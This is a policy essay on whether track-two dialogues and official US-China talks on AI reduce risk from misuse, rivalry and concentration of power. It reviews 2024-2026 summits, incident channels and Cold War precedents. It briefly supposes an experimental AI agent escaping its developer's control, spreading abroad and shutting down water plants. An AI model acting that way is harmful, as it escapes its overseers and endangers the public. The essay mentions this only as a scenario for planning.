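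Terrorists could use AI to help make a virus even if states weren't rivals. Amodei argues that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Developers in a hurry may do this badly, but they are often hurrying to compete with another company. Once a developer has released an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify), no later agreement between governments can remove it from people's computers. Cooperation between governments would still reduce the danger somewhat. But tension may lead states to invest in defences that also work against criminals, which was one reason Clare was unsure of the overall effect of tension.

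The share for misuse as a whole therefore depends on who is likely to do the harm. Suppose that easing rivalry would remove 90% of the danger from governments but only 10% of the danger from everyone else. If governments account for 25% of all misuse risk, s_i is 30%. If they account for 5%, it is 14%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a funder who mainly fears a lone attacker with a pathogen should expect little from diplomacy, while one who mainly fears AI weapons in a war over Taiwan should expect a lot.

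### Concentration of power

Rivalry gives leaders a reason, or an excuse, to put the strongest AI systems under the control of a few people. A secret national project would do this directly, and victory over a foreign rival might do it too. Clare puts the chance of the winner of a war ruling the whole world permanently at only one in 10,000. That estimate doesn't include a dictatorship that lasted 50 years or ruled only half the world, which would also be terrible.

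Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead, partly because he feared superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. Rendall and colleagues share this fear but reply that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. A president in sole control of superintelligence would have very powerful means of coercing and manipulating voters, whether or not that control came from winning a race with China.

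Much of the risk of extreme power concentration has nothing to do with foreign enemies. Amadori and colleagues describe a group of experts who expect AI to take over much of the work people do without giving any country military dominance. Even then, the owners of a few companies might collect most of the world's income, and a government that no longer needed its citizens' labour or taxes might stop listening to them. Peace between the United States and China would do little to prevent either outcome, and could sometimes make matters worse, since a foreign rival can also restrain a ruler. A high value of s_i is therefore harder to defend for this risk than for any other AI risk.

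## Track-two dialogues: what they do and how to judge their effect

A funder needs to know both the share of risk that would disappear if rivalry eased and q, how much of that easing a given programme would achieve. Foundations often fund track-two dialogues because they can bring scholars and retired officials together but can't make two governments negotiate.

### How a dialogue works

An institution in each country usually convenes the talks. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing convene the best-known US-China series on AI. In Brookings' webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, described how the series began. After a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former vice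 foreign minister who chaired the centre, and the two teams first met that October. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams meet in neutral countries, and two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the talks.

Convenors look for people who know the subject and whom government officials will still listen to. Colin Kahl, who has led the American team, was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration. Xiao said the Chinese side draws on a pool of nearly 30 experts, who meet among themselves between rounds.

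The discussions are off the record. Chris Meserole, who helped to start the dialogue, recalled that publishing nothing for the first few years eased the pressure on the teams. They also had dinner together, and Meserole thinks the friendships kept the dialogue going through the pandemic, when they could meet only by video. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems fail. If each side thinks the other doesn't understand the dangers, both have a reason to rush their own systems into service. Meserole believes the memos weakened that reason.

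The teams also play through crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which an AI weapon causes an accident, designed so that either country could have been responsible. Another US-China series ran a similar exercise, which a participant described in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). In that exercise, an imaginary country's weapon kills a pilot from another because its algorithm made a mistake. The players realised that nobody would believe this explanation unless the country had already done a lot of work on testing and openness. The group went on to draft standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents.

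Ideas then have to reach officials. Before the Thailand meeting in May 2024, the American participants in that series discussed their plans with Pentagon officials and arranged to report back afterwards. One of them, a former senior official, told DefenseScoop that people like him also debrief old colleagues over a beer and hope the Chinese participants do the same with theirs. He assumed that Chinese intelligence was also collecting information on the meetings, which he didn't mind because its reports might reach Beijing faster.

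Governments can ignore what track-two dialogues produce. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings talks, sees this as an advantage, because experts can try out an idea while both governments keep "total deniability".

### The main US-China dialogues

In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation founded by Brian Tse, counted eight track 1.5 or track-two dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022. Only two were mainly about the safety of the most advanced models. There were at least 40 dialogues on all subjects between the United States and China alone. Concordia's count of AI dialogues had reached 12 by September 2026, according to Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk.

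The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue concentrates on military AI. It had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Its main public product is a glossary, which the teams began to publish in August 2024. The glossary sets out how each government's agencies define terms such as "autonomous weapons system", rather than proposing a single definition, so that readers can see where the two governments differ. Written definitions can help the two sides understand each other. In the series that met in Thailand, they had talked past each other about autonomous weapons until they put their definitions on paper, according to Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who took part.

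The International Dialogues on AI Safety are a series of meetings between scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. There have been five since October 2023, at Ditchley Park (England), Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li, describes the best-known result, a statement from the Beijing meeting in March 2024 that named five "red lines". Two of these are that no AI system should help develop weapons of mass destruction or copy itself without human approval. Of the dialogues described here, this series deals most directly with misalignment.

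The third dialogue is about commerce. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the eighth round of their digital-economy dialogue in Beijing in October 2025. The consensus text, published by the National Committee as *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025), contains 20 recommendations, six in its chapter on AI. These include an agreement between the two governments not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres, and a high-level dialogue on loss of control that includes the leading AI companies. The participants also noticed that the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so two delegations can endorse "AI safety" and mean different things by it.

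AI also comes up in a broader track 1.5 dialogue, which held its third round in Beijing in August 2026. Chinese government agencies took part alongside think tanks and the Asia Society from the United States, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

### Did the talks lead to the 2024 nuclear statement?

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. People credit this result to track two more often than any other. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* makes the strongest claim, that five years of Brookings–Tsinghua discussions laid the groundwork for the presidents' decision. Kahl was more careful at the webinar. He said the teams had found they agreed on the principle, and that they were proud the presidents had endorsed it.

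The timing supports the participants' claim of a connection between their dialogue and the summit. Brookings reported in April 2024, seven months before the summit, that both teams thought humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, so the participants didn't first see the connection afterward. Fu Ying's career in the foreign ministry also made her a plausible messenger.

But none of these accounts names a Chinese official who took the idea from the dialogue to Xi, and they all come from the institution that ran it. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) describes the leaders as building on the official AI talks and on United Nations resolutions, and doesn't mention private experts in that passage. The omission is only weak evidence that the dialogue had no influence, since governments seldom thank private experts in public.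 The deniability that makes these talks useful also makes it hard to find evidence of what they achieve.

A simpler explanation is that official pressure could have produced the same sentence, which required China to give up very little, even if Brookings and Tsinghua had never met. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that the United States had already committed itself to human control in its 2022 review of nuclear policy, and again in a national security memo the month before the summit. Only China still had to agree. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, Washington had been pressing Beijing for months to drop its resistance to nuclear talks. Biden was also about to leave office and wanted a result.

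The dialogue may still have helped. A Chinese official who suspected an American trap could have asked experts who had discussed the idea with Americans for five years, and been told it was safe to accept. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it happened. A one-in-five chance that there would have been no statement without the talks seems generous but not absurd.

A participant in the Thailand series made a similar claim to DefenseScoop about the November 2023 summit in San Francisco. Without track two, the participant said, AI probably wouldn't have been among the summit's seven results, because officials had to become comfortable with the subject before they could recommend it to their leaders. This is at least a definite claim about what would otherwise have happened, but it comes from an anonymous participant, and ChatGPT had already made AI a subject for every government. China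 had also attended the British AI safety summit at Bletchley Park two weeks before Biden and Xi met.

### Pugwash and the missile treaty

The classic case of experts influencing a superpower concerns missile defence. In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War began to meet at the Pugwash conferences. In the mid-1960s American scientists argued there, and in a smaller Soviet-American study group, that missile defences would speed up the arms race because each side would build more missiles to get past the other's defences. Many Soviet officials found this perverse, since such defences looked purely protective. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same argument when the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made it to him in 1967. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences.

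In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists who had heard the case from Americans helped to change their government's mind. He also argues that the closed Soviet system let few outsiders reach the leadership, but those who did could have a large influence, because few others could block a change once the leaders wanted it. If China works in a similar way, one well-connected participant may have more influence than a dozen distinguished professors.

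The evidence is better than anything we have on AI dialogues. Evangelista could interview Soviet participants and use Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War, so he could examine the side whose view had changed. But other factors could also explain the treaty. The United States had started to build its own missile defence, which gave Moscow a reason to bargain. Moscow's system was expensive and technically weak. And McNamara had made the scientists' argument through official channels, so the Soviet leaders would have heard it anyway. The scientists probably contributed, but it is hard to say how much.

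The case also suggests that a funder may have to wait a long time for results, and longer for evidence of them. The treaty came about eight years after the first discussions, and Evangelista's book came out 27 years after the treaty. We should therefore expect the evidence on Brookings–Tsinghua to be thin in 2026, whether or not the talks worked. A funder who thinks the decisive years for AI will come before 2030 should worry more about the wait for results than the wait for evidence.

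### Why the record flatters dialogues

People remember Pugwash because there was a treaty. Its conferences met year after year, but few people outside the field could name more than one meeting that mattered. Studying only the famous cases makes dialogues look more effective than they are. To estimate q, a funder needs the average over all the dialogues that someone could have funded at the time, including those that stopped after two meetings.

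In *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), Dalia Dassa Kaye of the RAND Corporation examined track-two dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia, where most of the conflicts remained unresolved. She distinguished between changing participants' minds, spreading their ideas at home and getting governments to act on them. She found more evidence of changed minds than of government action. Peter Jones, who has organised such dialogues himself, discusses the same gap in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), using the term "transfer" for moving results from the dialogue to people with power. Neither book gives a success rate that a funder could use for q. Much of this literature also relies on interviews with participants, who have spent years on the work and would like it to have mattered.

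A small survey by Kimmel suggests that people involved in track-two work are more optimistic about official AI talks than former officials are. He asked seven former US officials who had negotiated with China, and six people involved in track-two work or AI safety, to rate 12 possible topics for such talks. Both groups thought the topics valuable. The former officials gave only two of them a better than even chance of progress, while the second group was more hopeful about nearly all of them. The survey can't settle which group is right, because it covered only 13 people, found mostly through one man's contacts, and officials who have been through failed talks may be too pessimistic. But it does suggest that a funder who hears only from convenors is hearing from the more optimistic group.

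A dialogue can also appear successful by coincidence. The digital-economy text has 20 recommendations. If each of the 40 or more US-China dialogues produced as many, there would be at least 800, and almost any sensible government action would match one. For example, the text called for official talks on AI safety seven months before Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. But Biden and Xi had agreed to the same thing in 2023, so the idea was not new to either government.

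Dates can help test such claims. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the statements from Ditchley and Beijing informed later official negotiations. At Davos in January 2024, two months before the Beijing statement, China's premier, Li Qiang, spoke of red lines that AI must not cross. The Ditchley meeting was early enough to have influenced him, but the participants in Beijing may have adopted a phrase that Chinese leaders were already using.

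### How dialogues fail

Trust takes years to build, so convenors of a dialogue have good reason to keep inviting the same people, but after a while everyone knows what everyone else will say. This will show in the attendance lists and in agendas that barely change while the technology does. *International AI safety dialogues*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, advises convenors to consider how many participants to replace each time. A dialogue can also include the wrong people. In 2024 Concordia found that most participants in AI dialogues were foreign-policy and military experts, with fewer scientists, company representatives or biosecurity specialists.

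The Chinese experts may also have nobody in government to report to. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) names Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council, as experts with strong government connections. Many professors with impressive titles lack such connections. One sign of this is that the Chinese participants never come back with a question or an objection from a ministry. But participants who are close to the state may only repeat its position. Li notes that Western researchers often can't tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view.

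American participants also lose access when the president changes, because their former colleagues leave government. A former official who could easily get a meeting at the Pentagon in 2024 may not get one in 2026. Even a participant with good contacts may reach the wrong office. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), neither government has yet brought technical knowledge of AI models and authority over national security together in one place.

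The most common failure is probably a good document that no official uses. Li thinks the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary is more precise than the US government's work on AI terms, but no process passes its definitions to the US agency that sets technical standards. A funder can check whether officials used a dialogue's work by searching later government documents for its distinctive wording or proposals. General phrases such as "human control" are poor evidence of influence, because officials could have got them elsewhere.

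Convenors can avoid visible failure by choosing easy subjects. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* picks topics on which more than 40 American and Chinese documents already overlap, and leaves out the most sensitive ones. This makes agreement more likely, but may make it less useful, since the governments were already close. The best topics are probably those where the two sides' interests overlap but officials haven't yet worked out what to do, such as how to investigate an accident with an AI weapon.

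### A checklist for a proposed dialogue

- Who outside the room should do something differently, and by when? "The Pentagon adopts a rule on investigating AI accidents by 2028" is a goal someone can check. "Better mutual understanding" isn't.
- Which participants on each side have briefed the relevant office in the past year? Former job titles are a poor substitute.
- Who is attending for the first time, and does anyone in the room build or test advanced models?
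- Do the two governments already agree on the topic? If so, what would the dialogue add?
- Would the meeting happen without this grant, or do any of the existing dialogues already cover the subject?
- What must participants keep to themselves? IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that talks about AI risks can spread dangerous know-how or reveal what a country's systems can do.
- What came of all the convenor's earlier dialogues, including the ones that led nowhere?
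- Who will judge the results? It should be someone outside the project who can interview officials who weren't at the meetings, and who writes down before the first round what would count as success.
- What is q? Suppose there is a 5% chance that the governments adopt the main proposal, a 20% chance that they wouldn't have done so anyway, and the proposal would bring 1% of the attainable fall in rivalry. Then q is one in 10,000, a fifth of what the dialogue in the earlier invented example needed to match direct work.

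## Official talks between Washington and Beijing

Officials can commit their governments, unlike the experts in a track-two dialogue. Whether they have done so on AI can be judged on a scale of four grades. The lowest is words, a statement that requires nobody to act differently. The second is a channel, a standing arrangement for officials to reach each other. The third is a rule, which requires or forbids a government to do something, clearly enough that others would recognise a breach. The highest is a verified rule, which the other side also has some way to check. Officials can use a channel to clear up a misunderstanding, but only a rule restricts what a government or its companies do with AI.

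### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, who both worked on technology policy, led the American team. China's foreign ministry sent officials from its department for North America and Oceania. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss AI risks and countermeasures, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade.

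Asia Society is less impressed by the American team. It says generalists ran the talks on both sides, and neither delegation came from an institution with both technical knowledge of advanced models and authority over them. It considers this the main reason the channel didn't survive the change of president in Washington. A little evidence supports this view. The US government's AI Safety Institute, which tests models, survived the same transition under a new name, while the State Department post that Center had held did not. But new presidents often drop their predecessors' diplomatic projects, so a better-staffed channel might have ended too.

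In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which was already American policy. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither president made his restraint conditional on the other's. The two governments negotiated when and where to announce the policy, and each would presumably have followed it anyway.

The statement also leaves out most of what AI might do in a nuclear crisis. If an AI system produces a missile warning and a president has a few minutes to respond, the president still makes the decision, but the system has largely shaped it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* in the newsletter aisafetychina. He wants the two countries to work out detailed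 methods for assessing and controlling the risks, and to bring in Britain, France and Russia. Until those methods exist, the Lima statement remains a declaration, though it is closer to a rule than most such statements because it names a specific act.

### Three summits in 2026

Formal talks on AI risks then stopped for about two years. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model to the public. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the effort to restart talks. A Chinese think tank asked for access to the model, and Amodei refused.

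When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, the two presidents agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals. The Chinese government gave no details of its aims, but before the summit its ambassador in Washington had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a wider agenda. Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, while Washington issued no matching statement in the following weeks, according to Asia Society. Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks, but they started after about 18 weeks.

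Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on September 20 for talks focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under the mechanism for trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The AI talks had therefore moved from the diplomats who met in Geneva to the officials who negotiate tariffs. One clear advantage of this change is that both presidents pay attention to trade and to the people who handle it.

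Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the most useful result so far. The governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match almost word for word, except that the Americans write "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese write "AI". The difference matters because the White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to use Trump's new term. The term could also cause confusion, since researchers mean something much stronger by "superintelligence". An official who heard of a "super intelligence incident" might imagine something much rarer than a hacked chatbot.

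Nobody has explained publicly what the channel is for. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that the two countries had left the specifics for November because time had been very short. The open questions in Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November US-China AI dialogue discuss?") include nearly all those that a working channel has to answer: which incidents the governments must report, how fast, what information they must share, and what happens if one of them keeps quiet.

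The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). An accident with an AI weapon would be one reason to use these communications, though the memorandum isn't specific to AI.

The third summit, in Shenzhen on November 19, lasted about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying the agreement first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The second wording would leave smaller attacks to machines. Involvement is also a loose requirement, since an officer who approves 50 targets in ten minutes because the software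 recommends them is still involved.

The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't include this agreement. In the state news agency Xinhua's report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Yang and Wang (2026) write that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. They list superintelligence, farm goods and energy among the areas where Trump wanted more cooperation. Bessent may have presented a general remark by Xi as a military commitment, or the leaders may have agreed on more than Beijing wished to publish. In either case, Beijing has given its generals no public instruction that outsiders could hold them to.

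### The November exchange and the Miami summit

It is unclear whether the working-level exchange due in November took place. In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither government seems to have announced a separate session by early December. Officials may have met quietly or decided that the presidents' conversation was enough. That conversation lasted an hour and also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran, so it can't have settled many questions about how to classify AI incidents.

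Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Patrick (2026) reported in July, in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw it largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet. Trade will probably take up most of their time. They still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. Neither government appears to have published an AI agenda for Miami. AI is most likely to appear in the "action plan" for the whole relationship, which the two sides agreed in Shenzhen to draw up.

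### What the governments did in the same week

On November 16, the day Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department issued a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. It requires overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries to identify their end users (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need additional licences because Washington considers these countries likely routes for diversion. The United States and nine other countries had also just signed an agreement on AI supply chains. Asked about the agreement that day, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI (Zeng 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, "Foreign ministry: the two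 sides are in communication about the leaders' meeting").

The summit went ahead three days later. This supports those who think the two governments can compete over chips and still cooperate on safety, including Bessent, who said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". But neither side had to give anything up in the talks. Cooperation without concessions can survive almost any quarrel, so we can't tell from it whether an agreement that required concessions would survive too. Whether Washington should trade chips for safety commitments is a separate question, which depends on the harm such a bargain could do.

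In Shenzhen Trump also argued that rules on AI might slow innovation, whereas Xi wanted humans to stay in charge of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They had taken much the same positions at the White House in September. Xi's position is less of a concession than it seems, because a country that is behind in AI loses little by asking everyone to be careful. Trump's position matters more for what the talks can achieve soon, because a president who opposes global AI rules is unlikely to accept one that slows American companies. He might accept a rule on military AI, which would restrict the armed forces rather than companies.

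### The results so far

| Meeting | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | One round of official talks, with no second round | A channel that lapsed |
| Lima, November 2024 | Both presidents affirm human control over nuclear use | Words |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A promise to start an official AI dialogue | Words |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | A channel, with no published terms |
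| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans to take part in major military decisions, by Bessent's account | Words, from one side |

In two and a half years, the two governments have produced no rule on AI, verified or unverified. The clearest change in their conduct is that senior officials now discuss AI with each other, which they weren't doing in 2025. China also changed its stated position on nuclear weapons in 2024, but nobody outside the Chinese military can tell whether its practice changed.

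Both countries have become more careful about advanced models, but mostly for their own reasons. In September 2025, while official talks were frozen, a Chinese standards committee published a revised safety framework that covers loss of control and AI assistance with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Trump signed an order encouraging American developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. He signed it shortly after the May summit but three months before the first working talks, and Mythos is a more obvious cause of the order than anything Xi said in Beijing.

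MacCarthy and Schonander would object to a scale that ranks rules above channels for communication. They want government experts to meet regularly and share methods for testing models and reducing risks, and they think negotiating limits now would fail. Under their approach, each side would adopt good practices because they work, whatever the other did. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they criticise, wants an agreement that places some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.

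MacCarthy and Schonander are probably right about what is achievable next year. Shared testing methods could also reduce misalignment and misuse directly, even if the two countries remained as hostile as they are now. But their plan would do little about racing. An American company that skips tests because it fears a Chinese competitor usually knows how to run them already. It needs assurance that its competitor will run them too, and only a rule, preferably one whose compliance is verified, can provide that. So the talks most likely to succeed offer only modest support for the common-cause claim.

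### No single office to run the talks

Asia Society argues that a practical obstacle would remain even if both presidents wanted an agreement. Neither government has one body that combines technical testing, security powers and diplomacy, and in each country the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people with authority.

If an AI agent running on an American model broke into a Chinese bank's payment system and Beijing used the new channel to ask what was happening, the call might go to the Treasury, since Bessent leads the talks. His small staff would have to ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, whether the model could have done it. They would also have to ask the National Security Agency whether an American agency was behind the attack, and the developer whether it could shut the agent down. CAISI tests models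 only with companies' consent and can't order them to do anything. The National Security Agency has far more power, but a spy agency is an awkward partner for talks with China. The White House's cyber office has been trying to take the lead on advanced models, although its main job is defending networks.

A call from Washington to Beijing would meet similar problems. China's foreign ministry speaks for the country abroad but can't direct the ministries that run industry, policing and intelligence, and the armed forces have their own chain of command. The Cyberspace Administration, which approves public AI services, is mainly concerned with information control and data. CAISI's closest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of institutes, some of which test models, but the network itself doesn't. Chinese researchers say they need access to a system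 to assess its safety, and officials in Washington can easily take that as a request for American technology.

The choice of subject makes talks harder. The June order concentrates on models that can help with hacking, so American agencies are best prepared to talk about cyberattacks. But Chinese operations against American infrastructure have made cyberattacks among the most sensitive subjects the two sides could pick. Asia Society thinks weapons of mass destruction may be an easier place to start, because neither government wants terrorists to have them. The US Energy Department has experience with this subject, having tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024.

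The lack of a responsible office is a real obstacle, but it doesn't explain the whole record. Biden and Xi made their nuclear statement without a new agency, and Trump and Xi could publish a joint sentence on military AI without one. Such an office matters more for testing exchanges and incident reports, because officials have to judge technical facts quickly. It is missing partly because, for most of this period, neither country's president has treated AI safety talks as urgent.

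### What an outsider can add

Foundations cannot make Trump want a rule or decide what Xi tells his generals, but they could help draft the terms of the dialogue, channel and action plan that the two presidents have approved. Negotiators ran short of time in September, so a good draft that is ready when officials need one may have more effect than a better one a year later.

The most obvious shortage is staff. A funder could pay for an expert who has tested models to spend a year at the Treasury or the State Department, if the department's rules allow it. This would probably help more in Washington than in Beijing, where the foreign ministry already relies on outside experts such as Xue Lan and Fu Ying at Tsinghua. The funder would need to consider the expert's past employers, because in April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days for having worked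 as a researcher at Anthropic.

Outsiders could also draft the form that one government would send the other after an incident. It could cover what the system did, whether it is still running, who controls it, and whom to call. There is already some support for communicating about incidents. Bessent wants a direct line for serious ones, and Xiao Qian at Tsinghua and Cai Cuihong at Fudan University both proposed ways to report or communicate about them around the time of the May summit, aisafetychina reports. Cai added that China would not accept being placed in a framework that the United States alone had defined. A form written jointly by Chinese and American experts would avoid this objection, so the existing track-two groups could draft it.

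Technical experts have their clearest advantage over diplomats in defining terms. If "human involvement" meant that a named officer must have the time, information and authority to refuse an attack, Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement would start to look like a rule. The governments would then have something specific to argue about, but they would still have to agree on which attacks count as "major", and armed forces would resist a definition that slowed them down in a war.

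This work may still achieve little, because officials might ignore the draft or write an equally good one themselves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the governments adopt an outsider's incident protocol, a 30% chance that they would otherwise have had nothing as good, and that the protocol would bring 0.5% of the attainable fall in rivalry. Then q is 1.5 in 10,000. In the earlier invented example, a programme to ease rivalry needed a q of five in 10,000 to match direct work at the same cost, so the draft would be worth funding ahead of direct work only if it cost less than 30% as much. Hiring two experts for a few months might be worthwhile on that basis. A permanent institute to support the talks probably wouldn't be, unless officials had already promised to use it.

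## Confidence-building measures and verified limits

The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September is a confidence-building measure. Agreed limits would go further. But in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) suspect that it is too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out what they want from the technology.

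### What a warning can do

Suppose an American company loses control of an experimental AI agent, which spreads to servers abroad and starts shutting down pumps at Chinese water plants. Officials in Beijing, seeing an attack from American machines, may conclude that Washington ordered it and hit back within hours. A prompt message describing the accident and listing the servers involved would give them another explanation and help them stop the agent.

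The message wouldn't change why the company was in a hurry. Two governments can understand each other and still race, because each correctly expects the other to keep going. Better information weakens the motive to race only if that motive is based on a mistake. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China isn't racing to superintelligence, proof of that might reassure the US government. But China would deny having a secret programme whether or not it had one, so a denial wouldn't be enough.

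These measures therefore mostly affect one part of the misuse risk, the danger that governments start a war fought with AI by accident. They can also limit the damage from misalignment, since a rogue system does less harm if nobody mistakes its actions for an attack by another country, but they don't make models less likely to be misaligned. Governments could help each other act against criminals by sharing warnings when a powerful model is stolen. The measures hardly reduce the risk of concentrated power, because a leader can take part in them and still dismantle the courts at home. A funder should expect confidence-building measures to provide only part of the benefit of easing rivalry.

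### The hotline and the navies

The Cuban Missile Crisis showed that the American and Soviet governments couldn't communicate effectively in an emergency, as Miller (2020) recounts in *Nuclear Hotlines*. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline, a direct teletype link. Four years later, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't think the United States was joining the war.

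The two governments used the hotline dozens of times, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026). President Carter claimed to have sent his toughest message over it, and in 1983 the American defence secretary called it "invaluable in major crises". It is hard to know how many crises would have become worse without it. A hotline can also do harm. Miller notes that a government could use one to pass on false information, and that fast communication is unwelcome when haste is dangerous or some ambiguity would help.

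The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with a narrower problem, collisions between American and Soviet ships and threatening passes by their aircraft. It requires both navies to take steps to avoid collisions, stay out of each other's formations and keep surveillance ships at a safe distance, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It doesn't limit the size of either fleet. Naval staffs negotiated it in two nine-day sessions, and Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, attributes this speed to practical talks that drew little political attention. Officers from both sides then met every year to review incidents.

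Incidents fell substantially in the first decade, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), but they continued. Bogart's *Incidents at Sea* reports that a book on the subject lists more than 300 reportable incidents between 1972 and 2016, or about seven a year, including some with China's navy. In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American ships that were challenging Moscow's territorial claims in the Black Sea. The ramming was deliberate, and rules against accidents offer little protection from that. In 2016 the US Navy was still using the annual meeting to complain about dangerous Russian behaviour, according to Stars and Stripes (2016).

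The meetings continued even when relations soured in the 1980s over Afghanistan and the Soviet shooting-down of a Korean airliner, and they became the only direct contact between the two armed forces. The officers kept talking because both navies wanted to avoid losing ships by accident.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

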